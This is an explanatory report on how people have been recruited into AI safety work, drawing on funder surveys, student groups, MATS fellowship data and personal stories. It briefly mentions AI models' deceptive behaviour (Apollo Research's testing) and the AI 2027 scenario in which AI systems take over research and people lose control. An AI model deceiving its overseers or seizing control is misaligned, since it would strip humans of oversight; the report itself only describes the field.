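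Zhang and Warlop wanted to help people get from a reading group to a job. In late 2021 they asked discussion leaders on the Cambridge course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, to name promising participants, whom they then interviewed. The participants they chose were paid for ten hours a week during a six-week trial. They worked through a reading list by Evan Hubinger, the only mentor, and each wrote a clearer and longer version of an existing piece of research, usually an Alignment Forum post. SERI planned to publish 10 to 15 of these on LessWrong that December. Hubinger would then decide who could go on to two months of research with him.

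MATS could start this with few resources because it relied on an existing course and forum. The course had found people who would do the reading, and the forum supplied the material for the test and an audience for the results. MATS added a researcher who read each person's work closely and decided whether it was good enough, which few people on the course's video calls could have done.

Open Philanthropy gave $195,000 for the first round of SERI MATS and $1,008,127 for the second, partly to connect participants with researchers in Berkeley, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. By October 2022, SERI listed 17 mentors, including Krakovna, Soares and Ngo.

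Ryan Kidd, the physicist from Queensland, took part in the first round. He also flew from Australia to Icecone, where he met Cotra, Shlegeris and many of his future colleagues. During MATS he sent one of its organizers a document on how he would improve it, and they invited him to help run the programme. He has led it with Christian Smith since late 2022. When Bergal asked what had influenced him most, he ranked his effective altruism group first, *The Precipice* second and Icecone third.

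### Stanford in the newspapers

Gabriel Mukobi first heard that AI might wipe out humanity while taking a year off from Stanford during the pandemic, and found it hard to believe. He was mainly worried about animal welfare. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and by 2022 AI was advancing so fast that the warnings began to look prescient. That summer he announced a new group, Stanford AI Alignment. Like many of the activists Munson studied, he had joined a movement before he shared one of its main beliefs, though the progress in AI might have changed his mind anyway.

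The Washington Post described Mukobi's group in July 2023, in an article that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). AI safety groups had started on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe within a year and a half, many of them led by students whom Open Philanthropy paid. Mukobi had drawn his plan as a tree, in which a broad group of students was the soil and the most promising moved up through the roots into the trunk. He offered free bubble tea at an introduction to the group's for-credit seminar. About 100 students had completed the group's discussion programmes.

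Critics told the newspaper that the movement was unscientific and resembled a religion. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's AI ethics team, thought it had taken over the conversation and drawn attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. A spokesman for Open Philanthropy answered that those harms also deserved a strong response, and that the foundation had chosen the more speculative risks because few others were working on them.

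Mukobi said he understood why some people considered the movement cultish. His group had stopped giving away Bostrom's *Superintelligence* after an old racist message by Bostrom came to light, but Mukobi saw the message as Bostrom's failure, not the movement's. The article also points out that Mukobi's email advertising the seminar did not mention effective altruism. The seminar was about AI, and Harvard's founders had openly given their reasons for a different pitch, so the omission was not necessarily concealment.

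According to the article, undergraduate leaders could receive up to $80,000 a year, plus health insurance and group expenses. That maximum was about three times the average grant in autumn 2022, though even the average was a lot for running a student club.

### Georgia Tech in 2025–26

The Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative publishes more about its results than most groups. In the 2025–26 academic year it received 359 applications for its introductory programmes on technical research and policy, and accepted about 170. By the end, the technical discussion groups were about half their original size and the policy groups about 85 per cent. The initiative had 50 to 100 active members, and more than 15 had found paid fellowships or full-time jobs since its previous report.

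The organizers attributed their success largely to one-on-one conversations, and had about four a week with newcomers. They thought people seldom change their career plans just from reading blogs and listening to speakers. One organizer had dinner with a student called Parv and within about a week had recruited him to help run the group. Parv went on to a fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR.

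They also found that almost everyone who had completed a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in the field, had shown interest early. They therefore advised other groups to concentrate on a few highly motivated people. This makes sense if an organizer has only a few free hours, but it makes the results harder to interpret, because the students who got the most attention were those most likely to succeed without it.

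Some programmes run by Georgia Tech's AI safety initiative failed. About 40 people joined its groups for learning technical skills on their own with occasional help, but only two still work with the initiative. The organizers also set up six research projects for people who had finished the introductory programme, and expected two to be publishable. Most participants lacked time, and few professors at the university worked on AI safety and could supervise them.

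### Kairos and the search for founders

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy handed its programme for funding most university AI safety groups to Kairos, a small non-profit that already ran a mentoring programme for group organizers. Kairos had supported organizers at more than 35 universities. It replaced both programmes with the Pathfinder Fellowship. Effective altruism groups cannot apply to the fellowship, so they and AI safety groups now have separate funders as well as separate meetings.

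A Pathfinder fellow works with an experienced organizer for a semester and can get career advice from mentors at places such as METR and MATS. The fellowship pays for food, speakers and computing time. Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* says that groups without a legal entity get a payment card with a spending limit instead of money in an organizer's bank account. *Start an AI Safety Group with the Pathfinder Fellowship* lists stipends only for graduate students, so undergraduates no longer seem to receive the pay that had attracted so much criticism.

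Kairos helps students who have already decided to start or run a group. In 2026 it also began funding the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, whose organizers look for possible founders at universities without one. Only 37 of the top 100 American universities had a group. The organizers thought that the work discouraged capable students, as did the prospect of becoming "the AI safety person" on campus, usually alone. They offered advice and were considering doing some of the organizing themselves.

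Their list of priority universities includes New York University and the University of Southern California. Both had AI safety groups in 2022 or 2023, but those groups have apparently closed or become inactive. Effective altruism clubs could lose direction when a president graduated, and AI safety groups seem to have the same weakness.

### Employers and professors

Frickel and Gross expected recruits to meet a movement's advocates in laboratories and departments. Students did meet established members of the field at the retreats, but most of those members were employers, so the best recruits often left the university. Kaufman and Nadeau both took time off from Harvard to work at Redwood, and Bashkansky urged Wu not to settle for academia. Each of them could have become a professor and trained his own students.

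In his plan for Stanford, Mukobi went further and ruled out "targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors", because he feared for the group's reputation. The theory recommends nearly the opposite. Edwards, whose initiative supported the group, complained that people in AI safety reviewed each other's work on forums and had created "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". He was glad that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach a regular Stanford class on alignment.

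Some group members also did research with university laboratories. Bashkansky worked with Martin Wattenberg, a Harvard computer science professor, and one of his graduate students to measure how chatbots gradually stop following their instructions during a long conversation. An MIT undergraduate who became interested in AI safety through the student group now does research in MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, according to ERA's *Our Fellows*.

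Georgia Tech's organizers sought out professors. In 2025–26 they met with about eight for the first time, and started several research projects as a result. At least six faculty members promised to contribute to an AI safety research centre, and the dean of computing gave permission to go ahead.

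## What people in the field say brought them in: surveys since 2020

Kaufman, Wu and Nadeau gave much of the credit for their careers to people they had met, but Bergal chose their stories to make a case. Her employer, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also collected answers from several hundred other people in long surveys in 2020 and 2023 about what had led them to their work. In 2020 it also asked how they had first come across the ideas, which allows a comparison between how people started and what they later thought mattered.

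### Whom the funder asked

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel ran the first survey, which was by invitation only, between September and November 2020. They asked advisers in AI safety research, biosecurity, community-building and similar fields to recommend people who seemed to have especially valuable careers ahead of them. As a rough test, an adviser had to be willing to give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organization rather than lose the person from the field. Rose and Zabel invited 242 people and 217 replied, a very high rate for a form that probably took about three hours, though each respondent got $200.

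*Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021) describes an unusual group of respondents, of whom 61 per cent had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities and 39 per cent had a doctorate or were working on one. Forty-four per cent had been undergraduates at a top-15 university, compared with about 15 per cent in a broader survey of effective altruists the year before. Some respondents worked on biosecurity or on building the movement rather than on AI, and many were young and undecided.

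Rose and Zabel sought survey respondents whose promise the advisers had noticed since mid-2017. In *Introduction & Takeaways*, Rose estimated that most of the influences these people described dated from 2015 to 2018. The online course and the AI safety student groups did not exist then.

### First exposure

Respondents reported how they had first learned about effective altruism or related ideas, which included rationalist writing and Nick Bostrom's work on threats to human survival. These topics are broader than AI safety, so someone who first read an article about malaria charities and turned to AI three years later would give the article as their first exposure.

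Rose read and sorted every answer by hand. In 79 of the 217 cases, or 36 per cent, someone the respondent knew had played some part. A stricter count, of cases where that person was central to the story, came to about 26 per cent. If a friend mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and the respondent then read the whole book and spent a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose credited the novel. No one was named more than twice as the person who had made the introduction.

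Rose's 36 per cent counted only one-to-one relationships, such as a friend, a partner or a relative. The other 64 per cent could include students who went to a talk by the local effective altruism group or heard about it in a philosophy class. Still, many respondents had found the ideas by themselves, through a website, a book or a blog. Four had come across 80,000 Hours by searching online for information about careers that do good.

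The median age at first exposure was 20, and the mean was just over 21. About 27 per cent of respondents had first encountered the ideas by the age of 18, probably too early for most of them to have joined a university group. Rose reports that respondents, on average, thought 16 would have been the best age for them.

People then typically took two to four years to come to the advisers' attention, and the survey gives some idea of what happened in that time. Of the 217 respondents, 155 had had some contact with a local group, and 138 had not mentioned anyone they knew in connection with their first exposure. At least 76 people must therefore have met the ideas without a friend's help and also had contact with a group. Some of them may have first heard of the ideas at the group itself, which weakens this as evidence that people read first and met others later.

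### How the survey gave out credit

Rose and Zabel listed 34 influences, made up of organizations, pieces of writing, forums and groups, and asked respondents how each had affected the good they expected to do. Rose turned the answers into "impact points":

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Helped me a lot | +10 |
| Helped me | +3 |
| Slightly helped me | +1 |
| No significant interaction, or a neutral effect | 0 |
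| Slightly hindered me | −1 |
| Hindered me | −3 |
| Hindered me a lot | −10 |

Respondents could use "a lot" only three times in each direction. If someone ticked two answers for the same influence, Rose took the average. An influence's score was then

*share of impact points = points for this influence ÷ points for all influences together*

If three people rate a student group as "helped me a lot", "helped me" and "slightly hindered me", the group gets 10 + 3 − 1 = 12 points. If those three people gave out 240 points in total, the group's share is 5 per cent.

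Rose also calculated weighted scores, using a few advisers' estimates of the expected value of each respondent's career. If the three people in the example had weights of 10, 50 and 20, the group would get 100 + 150 − 20 = 230 weighted points, and the second person's mild approval would count for more than the first person's enthusiasm. Rose stressed that the weights were guesses. They also had odd effects. For example, OpenAI did much better on the weighted scores because its employees tended to have high weights and think well of their employer.

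On these measures, organizations got 60 to 70 per cent of the credit, books and other content 20 to 30 per cent, and groups and discussion platforms 10 to 20 per cent. But an organization can influence people through both reading and contact. 80,000 Hours publishes a website and also talks to people about their careers, while most of the points for the Centre for Effective Altruism came from its conferences. The share due to reading must therefore be larger than the 20 to 30 per cent for content, by an unknown amount.

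For another, open-ended question, respondents brainstormed at length and then chose the four things that had done most for their expected impact. Of the answers Rose could categorize, roughly 40 per cent were organizations, 30 per cent specific people, 15 per cent content and 10 per cent groups.

However, those percentages are based on only 38 per cent of the 867 answers. The rest were things like a supportive family, an open-minded temperament or "EA community". Specific people therefore made up about 12 per cent of all the answers, and pieces of content perhaps 6 per cent.

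### What happened when people saw a list

Local groups ranked first or tied with 80,000 Hours when respondents wrote down their influences unprompted, but ranked fourth or seventh, depending on the measure, when respondents chose from the list of 34.

Open Philanthropy itself ranked thirteenth or fifteenth when people answered freely, but first or second when they saw its name on the list. Respondents knew Open Philanthropy was asking, their answers weren't anonymous, and some may have been crediting it for the other organizations it funded. Rose advised readers to mostly ignore its ranking. The same problem must affect its grantees' rankings to some extent, though probably less.

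Rose also read 50 people's forms closely. About a fifth had named one organization, work or group among their most important influences, then preferred a different one when the same questionnaire showed them the list. The answers still have some value, but a difference of a few percentage points between two influences means very little.

### Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard

Respondents mentioned 66 different local groups. According to Rose, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 44 per cent of all the impact points that went to groups, or 53 per cent when weighted. University groups as a whole received 64 per cent, or 76 per cent when weighted.

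The four universities' groups received a strikingly large share of the credit given to local groups, but at most about 5 per cent of all impact points in the survey. Local groups together counted as one influence, and no single influence got more than 10 per cent of the points.

These groups also started earlier. Some groups at other leading universities began only in 2016 or later, so their members had had less time to build the kind of career that would get them into the survey. A fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they praised, and some said that running the group had drawn them further in. For them, the group was more like a first job than a source of persuasion. Members who only came to the dinners may have got much less out of it.

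### The 2023 survey

The team repeated the exercise in 2023 with 329 people, among them staff at AI companies and policy organizations as well as promising newcomers. Bergal published some of the results in 2026 in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Respondents again wrote down their four most important influences without a list to choose from. These are some of the answers:

| Influence | People, out of 329 | Share |
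|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |
| Redwood's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
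| AGI Safety Fundamentals, online | 5 | 2% |

University groups are clearly ahead, but mentions of writing are split among many authors, which makes writing look less important than it is. The six writers in the table got 101 mentions in total, against 120 for university groups and conferences. Respondents could name several of these, so the totals count mentions rather than people. Even so, the survey shows personal contact and reading fairly close together, with 80,000 Hours, which provides both, in between.

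LessWrong's 4 per cent is also misleading on its own, because many people first read Yudkowsky, its best-known author, there. If nobody named both, the two together influenced 49 people, or 15 per cent.

The online course's low figure partly reflects how new it was. Bergal writes that the survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, and the course opened to the public only in 2021. If 50 respondents had taken it by the time of the survey, its five mentions would mean that one in ten put it among their top four influences, which is respectable for a few weeks of video calls. If 200 had taken it, the result would be poor. The table doesn't show how many respondents had encountered each influence, so a low count could mean that few people encountered it or that it had little effect on them.

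The survey may also overstate the influence of recruitment programmes because the team found respondents partly through organizations that run them. Staff at these organizations are likely to think such programmes work and may have entered the field through one. If, for example, 30 of the 82 people who named a university group were in the survey only because they ran such groups, excluding them would lower the share from 25 to about 17 per cent. Bergal acknowledged this bias, and also that people might have had the funder's grantees in mind because the funder was asking. Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organization that her team was funding.

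80,000 Hours is an extreme example of how much the sample can matter. In its own 2022 survey of users, 61 per cent said it had influenced their careers more than any other effective altruism resource, and 7 per cent said the same of the Centre for Effective Altruism. In Bergal's survey, only 20 per cent put 80,000 Hours in their top four. The questions differed, since the 80,000 Hours question left out partners, parents and everything else outside the movement. But people who answer a careers service's questionnaire are also mostly people who found the service useful.

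### The wider movement

Anyone who identifies with effective altruism can fill in the EA Survey, which has run every year or two since 2014. Most respondents don't work on AI safety, so the results are only indirectly relevant. But it has separate questions about where people first heard of the movement and what was important for getting them involved, and it includes people who never became very committed.

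In *EA Survey 2022*, 22.6 per cent of respondents had first heard of effective altruism through a personal contact, 13.5 per cent through 80,000 Hours, and 13.1 per cent through a book, article or blog post. Forty-four per cent said personal contact had helped them get involved. In the 2024 survey, the newest, the share who had first heard of the movement through a personal contact had fallen to 17.9 per cent, and 45 per cent said personal contact had helped them get involved.

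Much of the gap between 18 and 45 per cent comes from the format of the questions rather than from contact becoming more important later. People could give only one answer about where they first heard of the movement, but they could tick as many factors as they liked for getting involved, and ticked 3.7 on average. The share naming 80,000 Hours rose even more between the two questions, from 15.8 to 59.2 per cent.

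A better comparison is between people highly engaged with the movement and people less engaged with it, because both groups answered the same questions.

| 2024 survey | Less engaged | Highly engaged |
|---|---|---|
| First heard through a personal contact | 15.6% | 19.9% |
| First heard through a local or university group | 6.4% | 10.1% |
| Personal contact helped them get involved | 26.5% | 60.9% |
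| A group helped | 19.0% | 40.5% |
| A book helped | 18.3% | 36.1% |
| An EA Global conference helped | 3.3% | 24.9% |
| 80,000 Hours helped | 55.8% | 62.1% |
| Scott Alexander's blog helped | about 31% | 20.6% |

Highly engaged people were only slightly more likely than less engaged people to have first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, but more than twice as likely to say that personal contact had helped them get involved. This is probably the best evidence in any of these surveys that commitment is linked to personal contact even when first exposure isn't.

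This evidence has two weaknesses. Books show almost the same pattern, since highly engaged people were also about twice as likely to credit one. They may have done more of everything, and so had more to credit. The pattern for conferences may also be partly circular. In 2020 the survey's scale gave going to EA Global as an example of "considerable engagement", and helping to lead a group as an example of the highest level. If the organizers kept those descriptions in later surveys, some people counted as highly engaged because they had gone to a conference.

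Blogs seem to attract many people who don't get very involved. Alexander's readers and people who credited GiveWell were more common among the less engaged respondents. People can enjoy a blog for years, or give to the charities GiveWell recommends, without wanting to do anything else.

The results of the 2024 survey depended partly on how respondents had reached the questionnaire. When its analysts excluded everyone who had come through 80,000 Hours, the share who credited 80,000 Hours with getting them involved fell from 59.2 to 53.2 per cent. Excluding those who had come through Alexander's blog lowered the blog's share from 25.4 to 16.8 per cent, but the overall ranking stayed much the same in these checks. An invited sample of 329 people could be more skewed, and nobody has published a similar check on it.

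In the 2024 survey, about a quarter of women had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew, compared with 15 per cent of men. Men were about twice as likely as women to have found it through LessWrong. The movement would probably have been even more male if it had relied on its forums alone.

### Neel Nanda and Ryan Kidd

Nanda read *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14. It led him to LessWrong and effective altruism, and he became curious about both. At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, the European summer camp, where he met people from the community in person. At Cambridge he made friends in the effective altruism group and began to feel that he should perhaps act on these ideas in his career.

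Nanda still expected to go into finance, and AI safety seemed to him "kind of weird and vague". In his second year he had a call with 80,000 Hours. The adviser persuaded him that he was being too perfectionist and could try the work without being sure he wanted to do it for life. The adviser also put him in touch with people who did it, some of whom he already knew but hadn't thought to ask for help.

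After graduating in 2020, he nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but instead spent a year on three internships in AI safety. He thought one had achieved almost nothing and another was a bit of a mess, partly because he was working remotely with an eight-hour time difference. The one at DeepMind convinced him that AI safety was a real career in which he could learn real skills. Anthropic then offered him a job, and there he found a mentor, Chris Olah, and a kind of research that suited him.

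In the 2020 survey's terms, Nanda's first exposure was a novel. The novel alone did not make him an AI safety researcher, since years later he was still planning to work in finance, but he might never have gone to the camp without it. The people he met gave him mostly practical help: introductions, reassurance, and a clearer picture of the job. He could have read descriptions of the work at DeepMind, but he needed to do some of it before it felt like an option.

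Kidd, who now runs MATS, also read the novel and LessWrong at school, but hardly anything came of it for years. He did not expect powerful AI to arrive soon until around 2020, when he came across the idea again through effective altruism while helping to run the group at his university in Queensland.

Kidd ranked that group first and the novel fourth in his answer to Bergal. He wrote that the group had introduced him to AI safety, although he had been reading a forum partly about AI since high school. Either the earlier reading made little impression on him, or he now counts only the exposure that led to his involvement. He could honestly give one answer to a survey question about his first exposure and another to a question about what introduced him to the field.

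Kidd's list leaves out the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, which he had completed. It includes an unsuccessful application for a job working on long-term risks at a research centre, because applying had led him to a researcher's ideas that he still uses. A survey would be unlikely to offer an unsuccessful job application as an option.

A third case shows how hard it can be to separate the influence of reading from that of personal contact. In 2015, somebody handed Marius Hobbhahn a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university. He went on to found Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. A survey could count either the book or the person who gave it to him as the influence. Hobbhahn gave more credit to the people he looked up to early on, who thought AI safety was important and nudged him towards it. He also named the grants that let him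 start research without worrying about money, and MATS, without which he says Apollo would not exist.

Together, the surveys and stories suggest that many people first came across the ideas on their own, and that contact with other people often came before a change of career. The first is fairly secure, at least for people who became involved before 2020. The second is likely but less certain, because the published totals don't follow the same individuals from one stage to the next. Researchers could check this with a simple table showing how many of the people who first met the ideas alone later named a person, group or event among their main influences, and how many named only books and websites.

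### The people who didn't answer

All of this evidence comes from people who stayed in the field. Rose described the data as primarily about success stories, and expected to learn little from it about people who started towards this work and then turned away. The figures exclude, for example, anyone who was put off by a freshers' fair stall and never came back. Rose did find that respondents reported negative feelings and effects more often for rationalist organizations and writing than for others. Since these respondents stayed anyway, many more people with the same reaction may have left.

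Because the surveys omit people who left, they also can't show how likely any influence was to bring somebody in. In 2023, 37 respondents named Yudkowsky's writing of any kind, although hundreds of thousands of people have read his novel, and 82 named university groups, which have had far fewer members. A group member was therefore much more likely than a reader to end up in this survey. But group members had already chosen to spend time on the subject, while many readers only wanted to read a story. A fair comparison would need readers and group members who had been equally interested at the start.

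People may also name an influence even if they think they would have done the same thing without it. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, counts a grant and a fellowship among the most important inputs to his career, but thinks he would probably have got there eventually anyway. Catherine Brewer guessed that having friends at Oxford who were thinking about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner. A survey that asks only for important influences will record both accounts in the same way as Hobbhahn's claim about MATS.

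### Compared with older movements

The 36 per cent figure looks far lower than the 60 to 90 per cent who joined through someone they knew in most of the groups that Snow and his colleagues compared. In Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement that Snow studied in the United States, strangers recruited only 18 per cent of 330 people who joined between 1966 and 1974.

As with the LessWrong surveys, though, Snow's figures show how people joined, while Rose's 36 per cent refers to how they heard of the ideas. For someone who read Bostrom alone at 18 and joined a student group with her roommate at 20, Snow would have recorded the roommate and Rose would have recorded Bostrom.

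The closest match in the newer surveys is the 61 per cent of highly engaged effective altruists who said personal contact had helped them get involved. That is just inside Snow's range, but it isn't the same measure either, because respondents could tick more than one answer and a friend might have been one of several influences.

Snow's recruits also differed from Kaufman and Nanda in that they already knew somebody in the movement, which spread from friend to friend. Kaufman made most of his close friends at Harvard in the AI safety reading group after he had joined it, and Nanda met his first contacts at a camp that a novel had led him to. Contact mattered a great deal for people like them, but the contact was with strangers whom the movement had brought together. Both kinds would count as "personal contact" in a questionnaire, and both fit Frickel and Gross's theory.

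### Newer evidence

Bergal warned readers against treating the 2023 figures as current. She thinks many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now more often encounter the subject directly. If so, the 2024 EA Survey will miss a larger share of newcomers than earlier EA Surveys did.

Later surveys of the field have mostly covered topics other than what brought people in. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields gave their estimates of the risk, forecasts for AI and views on where money should go. The published results do not cover how they entered the field.

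Kidd reported that personal recommendations were the largest source of applicants in one round of the MATS training programme, followed by posts on X, the AI Safety Fundamentals courses, LessWrong and 80,000 Hours, with student groups further down. The 2023 results were almost the reverse, with student groups first and the AI Safety Fundamentals course near the bottom. Hearing about a fellowship comes much later than becoming interested in AI safety, so someone who learned of MATS from a colleague may have joined a student group five years before. Only about a fifth of the participants in four recent rounds were undergraduates.

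## Entry into AI safety since ChatGPT, 2023–2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people soon began to read about AI catastrophe in publications unconnected to rationalists or effective altruists. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* magazine that he expected everyone on Earth to die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. Within a few years, training programmes were turning away most applicants.

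### Coming to AI safety directly

In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal gives her impression that newcomers now come to AI safety directly more often than through effective altruism. Her impression carries some weight because her team funds MATS, BlueDot Impact and many student groups, but nobody has published a count that would confirm it.

Application numbers at MATS give some indirect evidence that many new people are entering AI safety. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts* reports 1,184 completed applications for the fellowship's sixth round, between 878 and 1,454 for each of the next three, and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants had applied before. The remaining 1,640 or so still outnumber the applicants in any of the previous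 four rounds.

However, MATS deliberately took in a larger pool that summer, and the totals don't show how anyone first heard of the subject. Asking applicants whether they came across AI safety or effective altruism first, and in what year, could test Bergal's impression. If she is right, the share who found AI safety first should be clearly higher among people who started after 2022.

The subject newcomers encounter has also changed somewhat. *From Paperclips to Bombs* used a text classifier to track how the community wrote about AI risk. Discussion shifted towards more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT, and a little further after GPT-4. Most contributors wrote about the whole range of risks, so the community had not split into camps.

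Someone who joined Harvard's effective altruism programme in 2019 spent several weeks comparing charities and problems before reaching AI. A student who enters AI safety directly may never have done this, and may care about AI because they worry about cyberattacks or find machine learning interesting. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, suggests that a fellowship admitting many people without a strong prior commitment might lose more of them afterwards, but could make more difference to those who stay. Direct entry might therefore worsen placement figures while increasing the programmes' effect.

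### Popular works as a first exposure

Bergal's list of recent popular works includes *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by a former OpenAI employee, and *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and people may lose control within a few years. It also includes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and the videos that Aric Floyd presents. She thinks a few such works have been extremely influential, but that most people who produce such material should expect a small audience.

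There are no figures on how many people any of these works brought into the field. It may also be too early to judge, since Nanda read the Harry Potter novel at 14 and began his first AI safety internship only after university. But according to one reply under Bergal's post, many people, including some university students, started doing useful work less than a year after getting involved. So some people who first heard of AI risk from the 2025 book could have been among the summer 2026 applicants.

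John Sherman came to AI safety through Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*. He had worked in television and video for decades and "didn't know anything about AI" until he came across it, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He now runs a non-profit that explains the risk of extinction from AI to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a research organization in San Francisco, hired him as its director of public engagement but parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the race down.

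An article could convince Sherman of the danger, but it could hardly teach him what an established organization would tolerate from its spokesman. People in a reading group or a shared office usually learn this from each other. Sherman, whose skills suited campaigning rather than research, could join a growing effort to reach the public, whereas a forum reader convinced of the danger in 2008 had almost no position to move into.

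Yudkowsky and Soares had long treated persuading the public as a distraction, but in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and in March Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended the protest. The eight-week Frame Fellowship now trains people who make videos about AI safety for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

### Two thousand fellows a year

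People who want to do AI safety research now usually try to get a fellowship, in which newcomers work under a mentor for a few weeks or months. One such fellowship, MATS, offered a ten-week programme in autumn 2026 with $5,000 a month, housing, meals, travel and another $8,000 a month for computing (MATS, 2026). Student organizers started MATS in 2021 with one mentor, and by 2026 it had about 100.

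Żurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot put the field's full-time workforce at 2,000 to 3,000, so the fellowships would graduate about as many people in one year as the field employs. Both figures are rough, and Żurek points out that nobody has published a reliable estimate of the field's size in 2026. Some people do two or three fellowships in a row, so they would be counted more than once.

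Even so, these programmes reject nearly everyone. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage* follows the summer 2026 applicants, with duplicates removed:

| Stage reached | Applicants | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test task or an interview | 519 | 23.6% |
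| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Offered a place | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model did the first screening and also scored applicants at the next stage, where most of them dropped out. For the largest track, experimental research on AI systems, MATS combined the scores as follows:

*total = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills*

MATS first multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the mentors' work, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.60 if it was distant. Someone with a perfect research record in a distant field therefore lost 0.2 points out of a possible 1. This suits a programme that lasts only a few months, but it favours people who have already done similar research over newcomers. In 2009, people who wanted to spend time at the Singularity Institute only had to send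 Anna Salamon a short email as a first step.

Some programmes are more selective than MATS. Żurek found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, though she had not yet published the data. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship*, by the staff of another programme, reports that rates below 5 per cent are very common.

These rates make entry look harder than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Someone with a 3.5 per cent chance at each of ten fellowships would have about a 30 per cent chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.965¹⁰) if the decisions were independent. They aren't independent, because the same strong candidates tend to do well everywhere, so most applicants' chances are lower than that, though still higher than 3.5 per cent for anyone who keeps applying.

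### Too few people to supervise

Many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, according to Żurek, so a lack of places can't be the only obstacle. In late 2025 John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS and found that organizations lacked senior people who could supervise beginners. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, even if there is money to hire more.

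Employers therefore look for people who need little supervision, and a bad hire can do them serious harm. They rely most on their own experience of working with a candidate, or on that of a colleague they trust. An ordinary academic reference doesn't help much, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship lets employers watch someone for a few months, though some of Teichman's interviewees thought three months was often too short to tell independent researchers from those who do well only under close supervision.

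AI tools may be making the shortage worse. The interviewees said that beginners often accept badly designed AI-written code that experienced engineers notice. Organizations expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years. A commenter under Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of those who started studying AI safety seriously in the following year would never catch up with AI systems' research ability. Another replied that most of the field's value lay in helping people understand what was happening with AI, rather than in research.

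Teichman's report summarizes impressions from interviews, mostly about technical work, and MATS has an interest in showing that employers need fellowships. But Żurek's wider review also found shortages of experienced researchers, senior operations staff and grantmakers. There are only 30 to 60 such grantmakers worldwide. Her review is not fully independent evidence because she relied heavily on material from MATS and Coefficient Giving, and she had been involved in AI safety for only four months.

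This is awkward for Frickel and Gross's claim that more access to possible recruits makes a movement more likely to succeed. A simple way to put the problem is:

*newcomers the field can train = the smaller of (suitable recruits) and (supervisors × newcomers each can supervise)*

If 500 supervisors can each take two newcomers a year, the field can train only 1,000 people annually, even if the number of suitable recruits doubles from 2,000 to 4,000.

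The claim holds only "other things equal", so a shortage of supervisors doesn't disprove it. Frickel and Gross were also describing sustained contact between members and possible recruits, and an applicant rejected by a language model has had no contact with anyone. MATS had 2,203 applicants that summer but could offer places to only 126. By that standard, the number of applications is a poor measure of access, because AI safety has attracted far more interested people than it has had sustained contact with.

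The field's earlier recruiting may have contributed to its shortage of people with ten years' experience. Several of its best recruits left universities for non-profits and companies, where they had no doctoral students to train. But any field growing this fast would have a similar shortage.

### Choosing among so many applicants

With so many applicants, programmes might be able to pick better ones, but only if they can tell who is promising. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, cites a senior researcher who looked back at his first impressions of 60 junior researchers. His average rating had hardly changed, but individual ratings had moved up or down, with a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. He had first rated the two who did best as "somewhat above average" and "below average". This is one person's judgement, but if it is typical, the people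 just below the cutoff are about as good as those just above it.

Thomas-Walters, a professional programme evaluator who is new to AI safety, checked what 17 programmes had published about their results. None had compared participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She thinks a placement adds someone to the field only if the person would not have got there otherwise and the employer could not have found somebody equally good. Żurek's findings make the second condition doubtful for junior researchers, since so many of them are looking for work.

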